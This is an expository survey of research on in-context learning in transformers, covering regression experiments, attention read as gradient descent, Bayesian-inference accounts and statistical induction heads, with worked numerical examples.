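Function vectors represent the task that the examples in a prompt show, and later layers carry out that task using what the model learned in training, such as the names of capitals. But the examples can also follow a rule that did not appear in training and must be inferred from the prompt. This is hard to test with ordinary language, because almost any task might have appeared in the training text. Several groups have therefore trained small transformers on prompts made of numbers, with a new random rule for each prompt. Statistics has standard methods for finding such rules, so researchers can check how close a transformer comes to the best possible answer and which method its answers resemble.

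### Learning random functions from a prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues started with linear functions in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). Each input *x* was a list of 20 random numbers, and the output was y = w · x, where *w* is a list of 20 coefficients. A prompt listed inputs, each followed by its output (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on), and ended with an input that had no output. The researchers drew new coefficients for every prompt. They trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on these prompts alone, without any text, to predict each output from the pairs before it.

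The natural comparison is least squares, which picks the coefficients that give the smallest sum of squared errors on the examples. Without noise, 20 examples are enough to determine 20 coefficients, so least squares makes no error from then on. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

Memorisation can't explain this. The model met 32 million lists of coefficients in training, but even the closest of them would have given an error of about 0.2 on a new function. When Garg and colleagues allowed only 10,000 different lists, the closest would have given about 0.5, and the model still did almost as well as before. (With far fewer lists the outcome changes, and a later section takes up that threshold.)

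The model also performed well on some prompts unlike those in training. In one test, the researchers fixed the sign of each coordinate across the example inputs, so the query almost always lay in a different region from all the examples. The error after 40 examples was still only 0.004, whereas a method that relied on the most similar example would have done much worse. Changing the scale of the inputs increased the error more, to 0.58 when they were three times as large as in training and 0.30 when they were a third as large. Least squares is unaffected by such a change, so what the model had learned depended partly on the scale of its training inputs.

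Garg and colleagues then trained separate transformers on harder kinds of function.

| Kind of function | Examples in the prompt | Transformer's error | Error of a standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with only 3 of the 20 coefficients not zero | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Decision tree with four levels of yes-or-no questions | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost) |
| Neural network with two layers | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (a network trained on the examples) |

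Lasso is a version of least squares that favours coefficients of zero, and XGBoost combines many small decision trees. The comparison on trees overstates the transformer's advantage. The trees to be learned depended only on whether each input number was positive or negative, and XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it received only the signs. The transformer had also trained on millions of trees of this type, while XGBoost is a general method with no prior training.

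Garg and colleagues usually trained on easier problems first. When they didn't, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell sharply. The delay varied with the random seed and tended to grow with the number of coefficients. With 50 coefficients, the loss barely moved in 500,000 steps. Garg and colleagues noted that the sharp drop resembled the sudden improvement that accompanies induction heads.

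### Which method the predictions resemble

Different methods can agree on most prompts, so the most useful comparisons come from prompts where standard methods disagree. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) looked for such prompts in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, using linear functions with eight coefficients.

When a prompt has fewer than eight examples, many lists of coefficients fit perfectly. In a smaller case with two coefficients and the single example x = (1, 1), y = 2, the coefficients (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit. By convention, least squares uses the list with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, here (1, 1). A 16-layer transformer closely matched least squares, with a squared difference below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. It agreed much less with methods that average the nearest examples or take a single step of gradient descent.

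With noisy outputs, an exact fit is a mistake because it fits the noise as well. Ridge regression avoids this with a penalty on large coefficients. It minimises

Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that there is only one coefficient and the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). The solution is then w = 10/(5 + λ). With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, which gives w = 2 and predicts 6 for a query of 3. With λ = 5 it gives w = 1 and predicts 3. The best λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the coefficients. Akyürek and colleagues varied both, and each time the λ that best described the transformer was also the best λ for the problem. (This is also what Bayesian inference would predict.)

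Only large models matched least squares. A one-layer transformer came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was not very close. Models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more came closest to least squares. Akyürek and colleagues describe these changes as phase transitions between algorithms. However, the closest method can switch abruptly even if the models' predictions change smoothly, much as an exact-match score can.

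Akyürek and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to read given quantities from a trained model's internal values. The sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its output, is an early step in many regression methods. It became readable around layer 7, and the least-squares coefficients around layer 12, which is the order expected of a regression method. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, and both quantities were stored in a more tangled form than in the algorithms they had built by hand.

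### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Gradient descent finds coefficients by improving a guess in small steps. For *N* examples, take half the average squared error as the loss:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step changes the coefficients in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The size of the step depends on the learning rate η:

Δw = −(η/N) Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

If the guess starts at zero, the term w · xᵢ vanishes, and one step gives w = (η/N) Σ yᵢ xᵢ. The prediction for a query x_q is then

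w · x_q = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, pointed out that an attention head can compute this directly. Without the softmax step, a head multiplies each value by the match between its key and the query, then adds up the results. If the keys are the inputs xᵢ, the values are the outputs yᵢ and the query is x_q, the head computes the sum above, and its output matrix can supply the factor η/N. This needs only simple weights. Each token holds an input together with its output, so the key and query matrices pick out the first part and the value matrix picks out the second.

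For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, the two attention scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. Multiplying each score by its value and adding gives 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. There are two examples, so the prediction is 30 × η/2. With η = 0.2 this is 3, half the correct answer. With η = 0.4 it is 6, which matches the rule "multiply by 2" even though the layer never computes the multiplier 2 as a separate quantity.

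Induction heads fit the same formula. Suppose each input is a word, written as a list with a 1 in that word's place and 0 everywhere else. Then xᵢ · x_q is 1 if the two words are the same and 0 if they differ, so the layer adds up whatever followed the earlier occurrences of the current word. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads may therefore be a special case of gradient descent. One could equally describe a step of gradient descent as a lookup in which partial matches also count.

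The transformer that Garg and colleagues trained can't have been taking a single gradient step. It did far better than one of the simple methods they compared it with, which averages yᵢxᵢ over the examples and uses the result as the coefficients. That method is the same as one gradient step from zero with η = 1.

### Whether training finds the same weights

To see whether training produces such a layer, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples. They compared it with a layer whose weights they set by hand, using the learning rate that worked best on average.

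The trained layer and the constructed one made almost identical predictions. On inputs outside the training range, both got worse in the same way. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and a layer with weights halfway between the two had the same loss as either. When applied repeatedly with a slightly smaller step size, both layers kept lowering the loss for 50 steps. The evidence for this small model is about as strong as it could be, because it includes the weights as well as the behaviour.

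A proof explains the match. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out which weights give one linear attention layer the lowest possible loss on random linear regression. The best layer takes one gradient step, with a separate step size for each direction in the input. If λᵢ is the variance of the inputs in direction *i* and *n* the number of examples, the step size is

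1 / ( ((n + 1)/n) λᵢ + (1/n) Σ λₖ )

where the sum runs over all directions. Adjusting the steps in this way is called preconditioning. It helps because plain gradient descent learns slowly in directions where the inputs hardly vary. Suppose that there are two directions, with variances of 1 and 0.25. Dividing by the variance would give steps of 1 and 4. With 20 examples the formula gives about 0.9 and 3.1, and with five examples about 0.7 and 1.8. The layer is more cautious when it has little evidence.

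These step sizes are fixed once training ends, so they suit the average prompt rather than the current one. For a single input with variance 1 and two examples, the formula gives a step size of 0.5. With that step size, the layer would output 7.5 instead of 6 on the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4).

The proof by Ahn and colleagues identifies the best weights but doesn't show that training reaches them. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) shows that it does for a single linear layer. It also shows that such models are not robust when the inputs in the prompt come from a different distribution than in training. One would expect this from fixed step sizes, and it may be related to the trouble that Garg and colleagues' larger transformer had with rescaled inputs.

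### More layers, more steps

A model can take several steps by stacking layers. In the construction, each layer also replaces each example's output yᵢ with the part that the prediction so far leaves unexplained. The next layer then runs the same computation on what remains. The steps below use η = 0.2 and the same two pairs.

| Layer | Outputs of the two examples on entering | Coefficient added | Prediction for the query 3 |
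|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.25 | 5.25 |

Each layer halves the remaining error, so a deeper model gets closer to the least-squares answer of 6. This would explain why Akyürek and colleagues found that shallow models behave most like a gradient step and deep ones most like least squares.

But when von Oswald and colleagues trained models with several linear layers, these did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. The researchers could reproduce the results with a variant they call GD++, in which each layer also transforms the inputs:

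xⱼ ← (I − γXXᵀ) xⱼ

The columns of *X* are the example inputs, *I* is the identity matrix and γ is a small number. The transformation shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they are largest. This makes their sizes in different directions more similar, so a single step size works better for all directions. Suppose that XXᵀ has the value 4 in one direction and 1 in another. With γ = 0.1, the inputs shrink by factors of 0.6 and 0.9, and the two values become 1.44 and 0.81, which reduces the ratio between them from 4 to about 1.8.

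In a model that ran the same layer twice, the trained weights again matched the hand-made ones. In a model with five different layers, the researchers had to tune ten extra numbers before GD++ agreed with the model, and their simple correction no longer lined up the weights. The evidence for deeper models therefore comes mostly from similar behaviour rather than matching weights.

The proofs also weaken with depth. For more than two layers, Ahn and colleagues showed only that certain preconditioned methods, including GD++, are critical points of the loss. The slope there is zero or arbitrarily close to zero, so training could settle at these points, but other critical points exist. In their experiments with three layers and five inputs, training approached the predicted weights and the loss fell almost to zero. As the theory predicts, the trained model corrected for the variance of the inputs,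 which plain gradient descent does not do.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that full transformers implement a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, instead of gradient descent. Near the solution, a typical second-order method roughly squares the error at each step, so an error of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001, while gradient descent only shrinks it by a constant factor. If this is right, a few extra layers would improve accuracy far more than a few extra gradient steps could. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, observe that researchers have not agreed on which algorithm full transformers use, even for linear regression.

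### How much training the ability needs

Lu and colleagues studied how many prompts a model must train on before it can do regression. They analyzed linear attention on problems with *d* inputs and derived the error in the limit of large *d*.

For a problem with *d* inputs, the layer has about *d*² adjustable weights, so it needs a number of training prompts proportional to *d*². The number of examples in each prompt must grow in proportion to *d*, because there are *d* coefficients to find. The number of distinct tasks must also grow in proportion to *d*. A model trained on a fixed number of prompts would therefore handle small problems and fail on large ones.

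The error doesn't fall steadily as training prompts are added. In the simplest case, with long prompts and unlimited tasks, it depends only on the variance of the noise, ρ, and on τ, the number of training prompts divided by *d*²:

error = 1 − τ + ρ/(1 − τ) if τ < 1

error = ρτ/(τ − 1) if τ > 1

With ρ = 0.01, the formula gives these values.

| Training prompts divided by *d*² | Error |
|---|---|
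| 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.02 |

Near τ = 1, the layer has just enough weights to fit every training prompt exactly, including the noise, but only with extreme weights that fail on new prompts. The resulting peak in error is part of a pattern statisticians call double descent. A penalty on large weights lowers the peak.

Lu and colleagues found the same peak in transformers with softmax attention and MLPs. The number of prompts at the peak grew as a power of *d*, with an exponent between 1.66 and 2.13 depending on the architecture, close to the predicted 2. Some steps in the derivation are heuristic, but the simulations agree with the formulas. The peak probably has no counterpart in language models, because it arises when a model trains repeatedly on a fixed set of prompts until it fits them, and language models mostly see new text at every step.

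### Softmax attention, separate tokens and curved functions

Real transformers differ from these models in several ways, the most important being their use of softmax. Softmax makes a head's output a weighted average of the values. In the running example, the scores of 3 and 6 become weights of about 5% and 95%, so the average of the values 2 and 4 is 3.9. For a query of 6, the right answer is 12, but the average is still about 4, and no larger query can raise it above 4. The output matrix can multiply the result by a fixed number, but no single number gives the right answer for both queries.

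Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head could not match a gradient step, but two heads did much better. For small scores *s*, the exponential eˢ is roughly 1 + s, so one head produces roughly the linear result plus an unwanted constant, which a second head can subtract. The trained weights showed this cancellation, though the layer still had difficulty reaching the loss of gradient descent. Layer normalisation also made the match worse.

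One can read the exponential in softmax attention as a kernel, a measure of similarity that lets a linear method learn curved functions. It may therefore be a mistake to treat softmax attention as a flawed copy of linear attention. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context by gradient descent with such a kernel.

MLPs are another way to fit curves instead of straight lines. An MLP can turn each input into features, and the attention layer can then take a gradient step on a linear model of those features. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves with ten example points each. A transformer with an MLP and one linear attention layer behaved very much like a network that had learned good features in advance and then adjusted its last layer by one gradient step.

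The construction also assumes that each token contains both an input and its output. In a normal prompt they are separate tokens, so the model has to combine them first. When von Oswald and colleagues trained two-layer models on separate tokens, the loss fell suddenly, and shortly before that the first layer began to draw on the neighbouring token. The finished model matched one gradient step rather than two, apparently because it used its first layer for copying. This division of labour resembles the one in the induction circuit. Softmax helped here, since the researchers could not get the model to train without it in the first layer.

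### Implicit fine-tuning in GPT models

All the transformers discussed so far were trained only on regression problems, with a loss that directly rewarded learning from the prompt, whereas language models are trained on text. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) tried to extend the idea to two existing GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters.

Their argument again drops the softmax. Let *X* contain the vectors for the query's own text, X′ those for the examples before it, and *q* the attention query. The head's output is then a sum of two terms:

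W_V X (W_K X)ᵀ q + W_V X′ (W_K X′)ᵀ q = (W₀ + ΔW) q

The first term, W₀q, is what the head would compute without examples in the prompt. The examples add ΔW, the sum of (W_V x′ᵢ)(W_K x′ᵢ)ᵀ over their tokens. A gradient step on a linear layer has the same form, a sum of error signals multiplied by inputs. Dai and colleagues therefore regard the values W_V x′ᵢ as "meta-gradients" and in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

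The resemblance in form proves little by itself, because one could rewrite a linear attention head with random weights in the same way. In real gradient descent, the error signal measures how far the model's output is from the target, but the formula doesn't require W_V x′ᵢ to measure an error. In the regression models, by contrast, researchers could identify the loss and check that the weights reduce it.

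So the case depends on the experiments. Dai and colleagues compared prompting to real fine-tuning on six classification datasets, mostly about sentence sentiment. To keep the comparison fair, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, taking one step on each example from the prompt, in the same order. Averaged over the datasets, the larger model got about 54% of answers right with no examples, 67% after fine-tuning and 76% with the examples in the prompt.

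In this model, prompting gave the right answer in 89% of the cases that fine-tuning had corrected. Prompting was right in 76% of all cases, so it would have got many of the corrected ones right however it works. The overlap on SST-5, a test with five grades of sentiment, is stronger evidence that the two methods work alike, because prompting got 72% of the corrected cases right there but only 47% of all cases.

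A more direct test compares how prompting and fine-tuning change the output of each attention layer. Dai and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average was 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, compared with almost exactly 0 for random changes. The similarity is real but small, since a cosine of 0.2 means an angle of about 78 degrees. Any two methods that make the correct label more likely might produce changes this similar.

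Momentum speeds up gradient descent by adding an average of earlier gradients to each step. Dai and colleagues also applied this idea to attention, adding an average of earlier values to its output. In models with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six few-shot tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. However, the change also gives more influence to recent tokens, which they acknowledge is known to help language models. The improvement therefore doesn't favour the gradient-descent account over this simpler explanation.

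In-context learning also differs from fine-tuning in how information flows. Fine-tuning computes the error at the output and passes it back through the layers, so even the first layer changes in response to the final answer. When a model reads a prompt, information moves only forward through the layers, so an early layer can't respond to an error that appears in a later one. Each layer might still carry out a gradient step on some loss of its own, as in the regression models, but this would not be fine-tuning in the usual sense.

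### The prompt as a weight update

The rewriting by Dai and colleagues holds only for attention without softmax. *Learning without training* (2025) also treats the prompt as an implicit weight change, but places the change in the MLP that follows attention, so the form of attention no longer matters.

Let *a* be the vector that the attention layer passes on for the query alone, and a + δ the vector it passes on when the prompt also contains examples. The MLP first multiplies this vector by a matrix *W*. The same result follows without the examples if one replaces *W* with

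W + (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying this by *a* gives *Wa* + *Wδ*, which is *W*(*a* + *δ*). Suppose these are single numbers, with *W* = 2, *a* = 3 and *δ* = 1. The examples change the product from 6 to 8, and raising *W* to 2⅔ while keeping *a* at 3 has the same effect.

In a simplified linear setting, *Learning without training* shows that the implicit update is exactly one step of gradient descent on the squared error of all the examples. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting coefficient of 0 and a learning rate of 0.2, the coefficient becomes 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, and the query 3 gives 6. (The loss here adds up the errors instead of averaging them, so 0.2 does the work that 0.4 did before.)

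The general identity holds exactly for any weights, including those of an untrained model that learns nothing from its prompt, because it only restates the effect δ in another form. It therefore explains little about learning. The update also depends on *a*, and therefore on the query, so each query has its own update, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of new weights for all queries. A prompt is useful because δ points in a helpful direction, and the identity does not explain why it does. In the linear setting, the explanation comes from the specific weights and attention assumed there.

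### The order of the examples

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) presents evidence against the idea that language models learn in context by gradient descent. It finds that pretrained models behave differently from gradient descent, for instance in how sensitive they are to the order of the examples in the prompt.

Order is a good test because the construction predicts that it won't matter. A gradient step on all the examples at once is a sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) give the same prediction whichever comes first. A language model can treat the two orders differently because it has information about positions and because each example can draw only on the text before it, so only the second example's vectors reflect the other example.

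A defender of the theory could reply that the model takes one step per example, as Dai and colleagues did in their fine-tuning, in which case order can matter. For example, with the conflicting examples (1, 2) and (1, 4) and a learning rate of 0.5 on half the squared error of each, a coefficient that starts at zero moves to 1 and then 2.5. In the reverse order, it moves to 2 and stays there. But this version predicts that later examples pull the result towards themselves, and that has to match the effect of order seen in the model. Dai and colleagues kept the same order in the prompt and in fine-tuning, so their scores do not test this.

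This objection does not affect the regression experiments, because their models were trained on regression. In those models, the weights of a single linear layer are conclusive evidence of gradient descent. In language models, the evidence for gradient descent is still a modest similarity between two sets of internal changes, and their sensitivity to order counts against the simplest version of the theory.

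## In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Gradient descent is a procedure for learning from a prompt. Bayesian inference instead defines the best prediction a model could make from a prompt, given the kind of text it trained on. Suppose a machine holds two coins. One lands heads (H) with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. The machine picks a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly, and the first three results are H, H, T. The first coin produces this sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and the second with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The probability that the machine picked the first coin was 0.5 at the start (the prior) and is now 0.128/0.160 = 0.8 (the posterior). The next toss is therefore heads with probability

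0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The general formula has the same two parts. Let θ stand for the hidden source of the prompt:

p(next token | prompt) = Σ p(next token | θ, prompt) p(θ | prompt), summed over θ

p(θ | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | θ) p(θ)

The first line is the posterior predictive distribution. It weights each hypothesis's prediction by the probability that the hypothesis is right, which statisticians call Bayesian model averaging. As *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) notes, θ can be anything from the style of a text to the coefficients of a regression problem. A model that computes this average learns from its prompt without changing its weights, because only the posterior changes.

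### Why minimising the loss leads to this answer

Nobody builds Bayes' rule into a transformer, but the training loss favours it. Of 1,000 training sequences from each coin, about 128 from the first and 32 from the second begin with H, H, T. Heads comes next in about 102 of the 128 and 6 of the 32, which is 68% of the total. The model sees the same three tokens in all 160 cases, so it has to give the same probability *q* for heads each time. Its average loss is

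−0.68 ln q − 0.32 ln(1 − q)

This loss is lowest at q = 0.68, where it equals 0.627. A model that settled on the more likely coin and answered 0.8 would have a loss of 0.667. The same reasoning applies to every other prompt. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives the general result: with unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect optimisation, a model trained on sequences from randomly drawn tasks computes exactly the posterior predictive distribution. Real training meets none of these conditions, so only experiments can show how close a model gets.

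Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, ran the coin example. They trained a two-layer transformer on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and another on coins with any bias from 0 to 1, all equally likely. After H, H, T, the correct probability of heads on the next toss is 0.68 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, because their priors differ. Both models followed the Bayesian predictions. On coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the first model's total loss over 256 tosses was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, and Bayesian theory predicts 2.290 bits.

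The models also made the errors that Bayesian inference would make. In another experiment, each of 64 tokens stood for a pair of symbols that changed independently. After training, Feder and Urbanke scrambled the token labels. A Bayesian predictor that still uses the old labels can never fully adapt. After 1,024 tokens in one such test, its loss was 2.299 bits per token higher than that of a predictor given the source, and the transformer's was 2.309 bits higher. Good prediction on the training distribution would not by itself explain why the two losses were so close.

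Some regularities needed larger models. When the pairing of symbols was hidden and changed with every sequence, two-layer models had an extra loss of 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs, close to the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer models reached 0.040 bits, compared with 0.038 for the full Bayesian predictor, but they had also trained on four times as many sequences. The Bayesian account therefore describes what a model gains by learning the structure of its data, but not how large the model must be to learn it.

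### Documents with a hidden concept

Language models learn to use the examples in a prompt even though they train on ordinary text rather than lists of examples. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that they can do this because documents are coherent. For example, a short biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word, a model must infer which kind of document the text comes from. The same inference helps it complete the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", because the examples share the step from name to nationality.

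They modelled each document with a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random from one step to the next and each state produces a token. The document's concept θ sets the probabilities of moving between states. To generate a document, one draws a concept and then runs the hidden Markov model with that concept's transition probabilities. The training text is a mixture of documents with different concepts.

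A prompt differs from this training text. A biography moves from "German" to an occupation, but the prompt moves from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which is very unlikely under any concept. The usual theorems about Bayesian inference don't cover this case, because they assume the observations come from the model's distribution. Xie and colleagues had to prove that the evidence within the examples can outweigh the misleading jumps between them.

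Let θ* be the concept behind the prompt. After *n* examples, the weight of any other concept θ relative to θ* is multiplied by exp(n rₙ), where

rₙ = (1/n) log [ p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) ]

If rₙ settles at a negative number, the other concept's weight shrinks exponentially. With rₙ = −0.5, it falls to e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, after ten examples. The proof shows that this happens for every wrong concept if θ* is distinguishable, which means that

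Σ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim, summed over the *k* tokens of an example

KLⱼ measures how much the two concepts differ in their predictions for token *j*. The terms on the right bound the error caused by starting each example afresh and by the delimiter, the token that separates examples. Suppose each token contributes 0.3 and the two errors add up to 2. Examples of five tokens then contribute 1.5, which is too little, while examples of ten tokens contribute 3, which is enough. Longer examples can therefore help even if the extra tokens have nothing to do with the answer.

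Under this condition, the model's most likely answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows without limit. The theorem also assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly, that θ* was among the training concepts, that θ* allows every transition between hidden states, and that no delimiter strongly favours one concept. If some concepts are too similar to distinguish, a second result gives a bound on the extra error that shrinks roughly as 1/*k*. Confusing these concepts does little harm because they make similar predictions.

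### A synthetic test of the theory

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated a dataset called GINC with five concepts and 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in all. Each hidden state combines an entity, such as Einstein, with a property, such as nationality. The entity usually stays the same from one token to the next, while the property changes in a pattern set by the concept. They trained transformers and LSTMs on these documents. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and has no attention heads. The prompts contained up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each.

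Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples, as the theory predicts. The table gives results for 64 examples of ten tokens each, with vocabularies of 50 and 150 tokens.

| Model | Loss (50 tokens) | Accuracy (50 tokens) | Loss (150 tokens) | Accuracy (150 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60% | 1.45 | 93% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81% | 1.28 | 98% |
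| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 85% | 1.28 | 98% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 96% | 1.31 | 99% |

Xie and colleagues point out that the 16-layer transformer beat the 12-layer one despite having the same loss, and suggest that size helps in ways the loss does not capture. The evidence is thin, since the margins of error overlap when the vocabulary is small and the difference vanishes when it is large. The LSTM is better evidence that loss doesn't determine in-context accuracy, because its loss was slightly higher than that of the larger transformers, but it was far more accurate with the small vocabulary. Prompts are improbable text, so two models can predict ordinary documents equally well and still handle prompts differently. The LSTM's success also shows that this kind of in-context learning doesn't require induction heads, or any attention at all.

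In-context learning failed when all the training documents shared one concept. It also failed when the documents contained random transitions, so seeing many different token sequences is not enough. A third failure came with prompts built from concepts that were not in the training data. The model had learned to select among five known concepts and could not learn a new one. The transformers that Garg and colleagues trained did learn new linear functions from a prompt, but their training covered linear functions very broadly.

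Experiments on GINC also reproduced two oddities of GPT-3. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%, and in some settings a few examples gave lower accuracy than none, probably because the prompt's unnatural format was distracting at first. In a small test, GPT-3 had to supply the last word of short passages. Its accuracy was 70.7% with five long examples and 69.8% with five short ones, even though the test passages were short. Repeating the short examples did not help. The higher accuracy with long examples fits the theory, but a difference of about one point is weak support.

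### Topics, and the distance from the ideal

Real text is not a mixture of hidden Markov models. *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption and lets θ be any continuous variable that captures the topic, the task and its format. It assumes that once θ is known, the examples contain no further information about the answer. It proves that few-shot prompting can at best match a classifier that knows the task, and matches it only if the examples determine θ with certainty.

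This suggests a way to choose examples. For each task, Wang and colleagues added a few new tokens to a small model's vocabulary and trained only their vectors, so that placing the tokens before a question made the right answer likely. The trained tokens stand in for θ. They then picked the examples after which the small model gave these tokens the highest probability. Examples chosen with a model of under 1 billion parameters also improved the accuracy of larger models, up to 175 billion parameters. Across eight GPT models and eight classification datasets, the average improvement over the baselines was significant. These results support the idea that models trained on similar text infer similar tasks. However, the method may also favour clear, typical examples, which would help under almost any theory.

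Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, asked how far a trained model is from the ideal predictor. For squared error, they split the average error into two parts:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. Suppose a model must estimate a coin's chance of heads after seeing H, H, T. The true value is 0.8 or 0.2, so the best estimate, 0.68, still has an average squared error of 0.0576. A model that answers 0.7 has an error of 0.058, and the difference of 0.0004 is its Bayes gap.

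Their main theorem concerns transformers trained on a mixture of regression tasks. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it bounds the average Bayes gap by

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

Here *N* is the number of training prompts, *p* their length, *m* the number of features the model computes from each example, *d* the number of inputs plus one, and α a measure of how smooth the ideal predictor is. More features allow a closer approximation, but they take more data to learn. When there are many inputs, the first term falls slowly as *m* grows. With 20 inputs and α = 1, halving it takes about 1,400 times as many features.

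Wakayama and Suzuki also showed that uncertainty about the type of task disappears exponentially fast as examples accumulate, so the remaining error depends on how hard the actual task is. If the inputs in the prompt come from a different distribution than the training inputs, only the Bayes gap grows. The bounds apply to a model whose attention weights all examples equally, whereas a real attention head can select relevant examples. They also assume that training finds the parameters with the lowest possible loss, which real training may not do.

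### Induction heads that count

Softmax attention has the right form for Bayesian averaging. If a head's scores were log 0.128 and log 0.032, the softmax would turn them into weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the values were also 0.8 and 0.2, the head's output would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. But attention heads read from earlier tokens rather than from a list of hypotheses, so a model has to reach the Bayesian answer in some other way.

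Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found a circuit that does this for Markov chains, sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it. They drew new transition probabilities at random for every sequence. If all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate for the probability that token *j* follows token *i* is

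(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k)

where cᵢⱼ counts how often *j* has followed *i* so far, Nᵢ is the number of times any token has followed *i*, and *k* is the size of the vocabulary. In the sequence A B A A B A, the first three As were followed by B, A and B. The probability that B comes next is therefore (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. A model that ignored the order and looked only at how common each letter is would favour A.

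The circuit is an induction circuit in which several earlier positions match. At the last A, the second-layer head divides its attention equally among the tokens that followed the earlier As (B, A and B), which gives B a weight of two thirds. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head because it counts continuations instead of copying a single one. Trained two-layer transformers had attention patterns that matched this design, and their predictions came close to the Bayesian optimum, but those of one-layer models never did.

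The models learned in stages. They first gave every token the same probability, then predicted from overall token frequencies, and after a long plateau switched quickly to counting transitions. The frequency stage seems to slow learning. When the researchers trained models on chains whose overall frequencies carried no information, the models learned to count transitions much sooner, even when tested on the original kind of chain. In a simplified model, the second layer moved towards its final form first and the first layer followed, which is the order Muşat and colleagues derived for ordinary induction heads.

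Plain counting gives 2/3 in the example above rather than the Bayesian 0.6, and it gives zero probability to anything that hasn't happened yet. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) showed how the same circuit can correct both problems. Many models place a special token at the beginning of every text. Suppose the second-layer head gives this token twice as much attention as each match, and the token's value is spread evenly over A and B. The token then adds one imaginary count to each letter, and the result is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. The more attention the head gives the special token, the stronger the prior.

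A second correction helps when the next token depends on several previous ones. If the vocabulary has ten tokens and the next one depends on the last three, there are 1,000 possible contexts, and most will not have occurred before. The head can also count partial matches, with a weight that grows exponentially with the number of matching tokens. If each matching token adds 2 to the attention score, a match on one token has a weight of e², or about 7, and a match on two has a weight of e⁴, or about 55. A full match then counts about as much as seven matches that are one token short, but partial matches determine the prediction when there is no full match. Language models used similar smoothing methods long before transformers.

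The trained transformers used whichever correction suited the data. With the special token and unrelated contexts, they matched the Bayesian optimum by adding imaginary counts. When contexts with the same recent tokens had similar continuations, they combined imaginary counts with partial matches. Without the special token, they relied on partial matches. In two-layer language models, Scherlis's idealised attention patterns left a quarter of an induction head's effect unexplained. Partial matching might also account for some of that quarter, but nobody has shown this.

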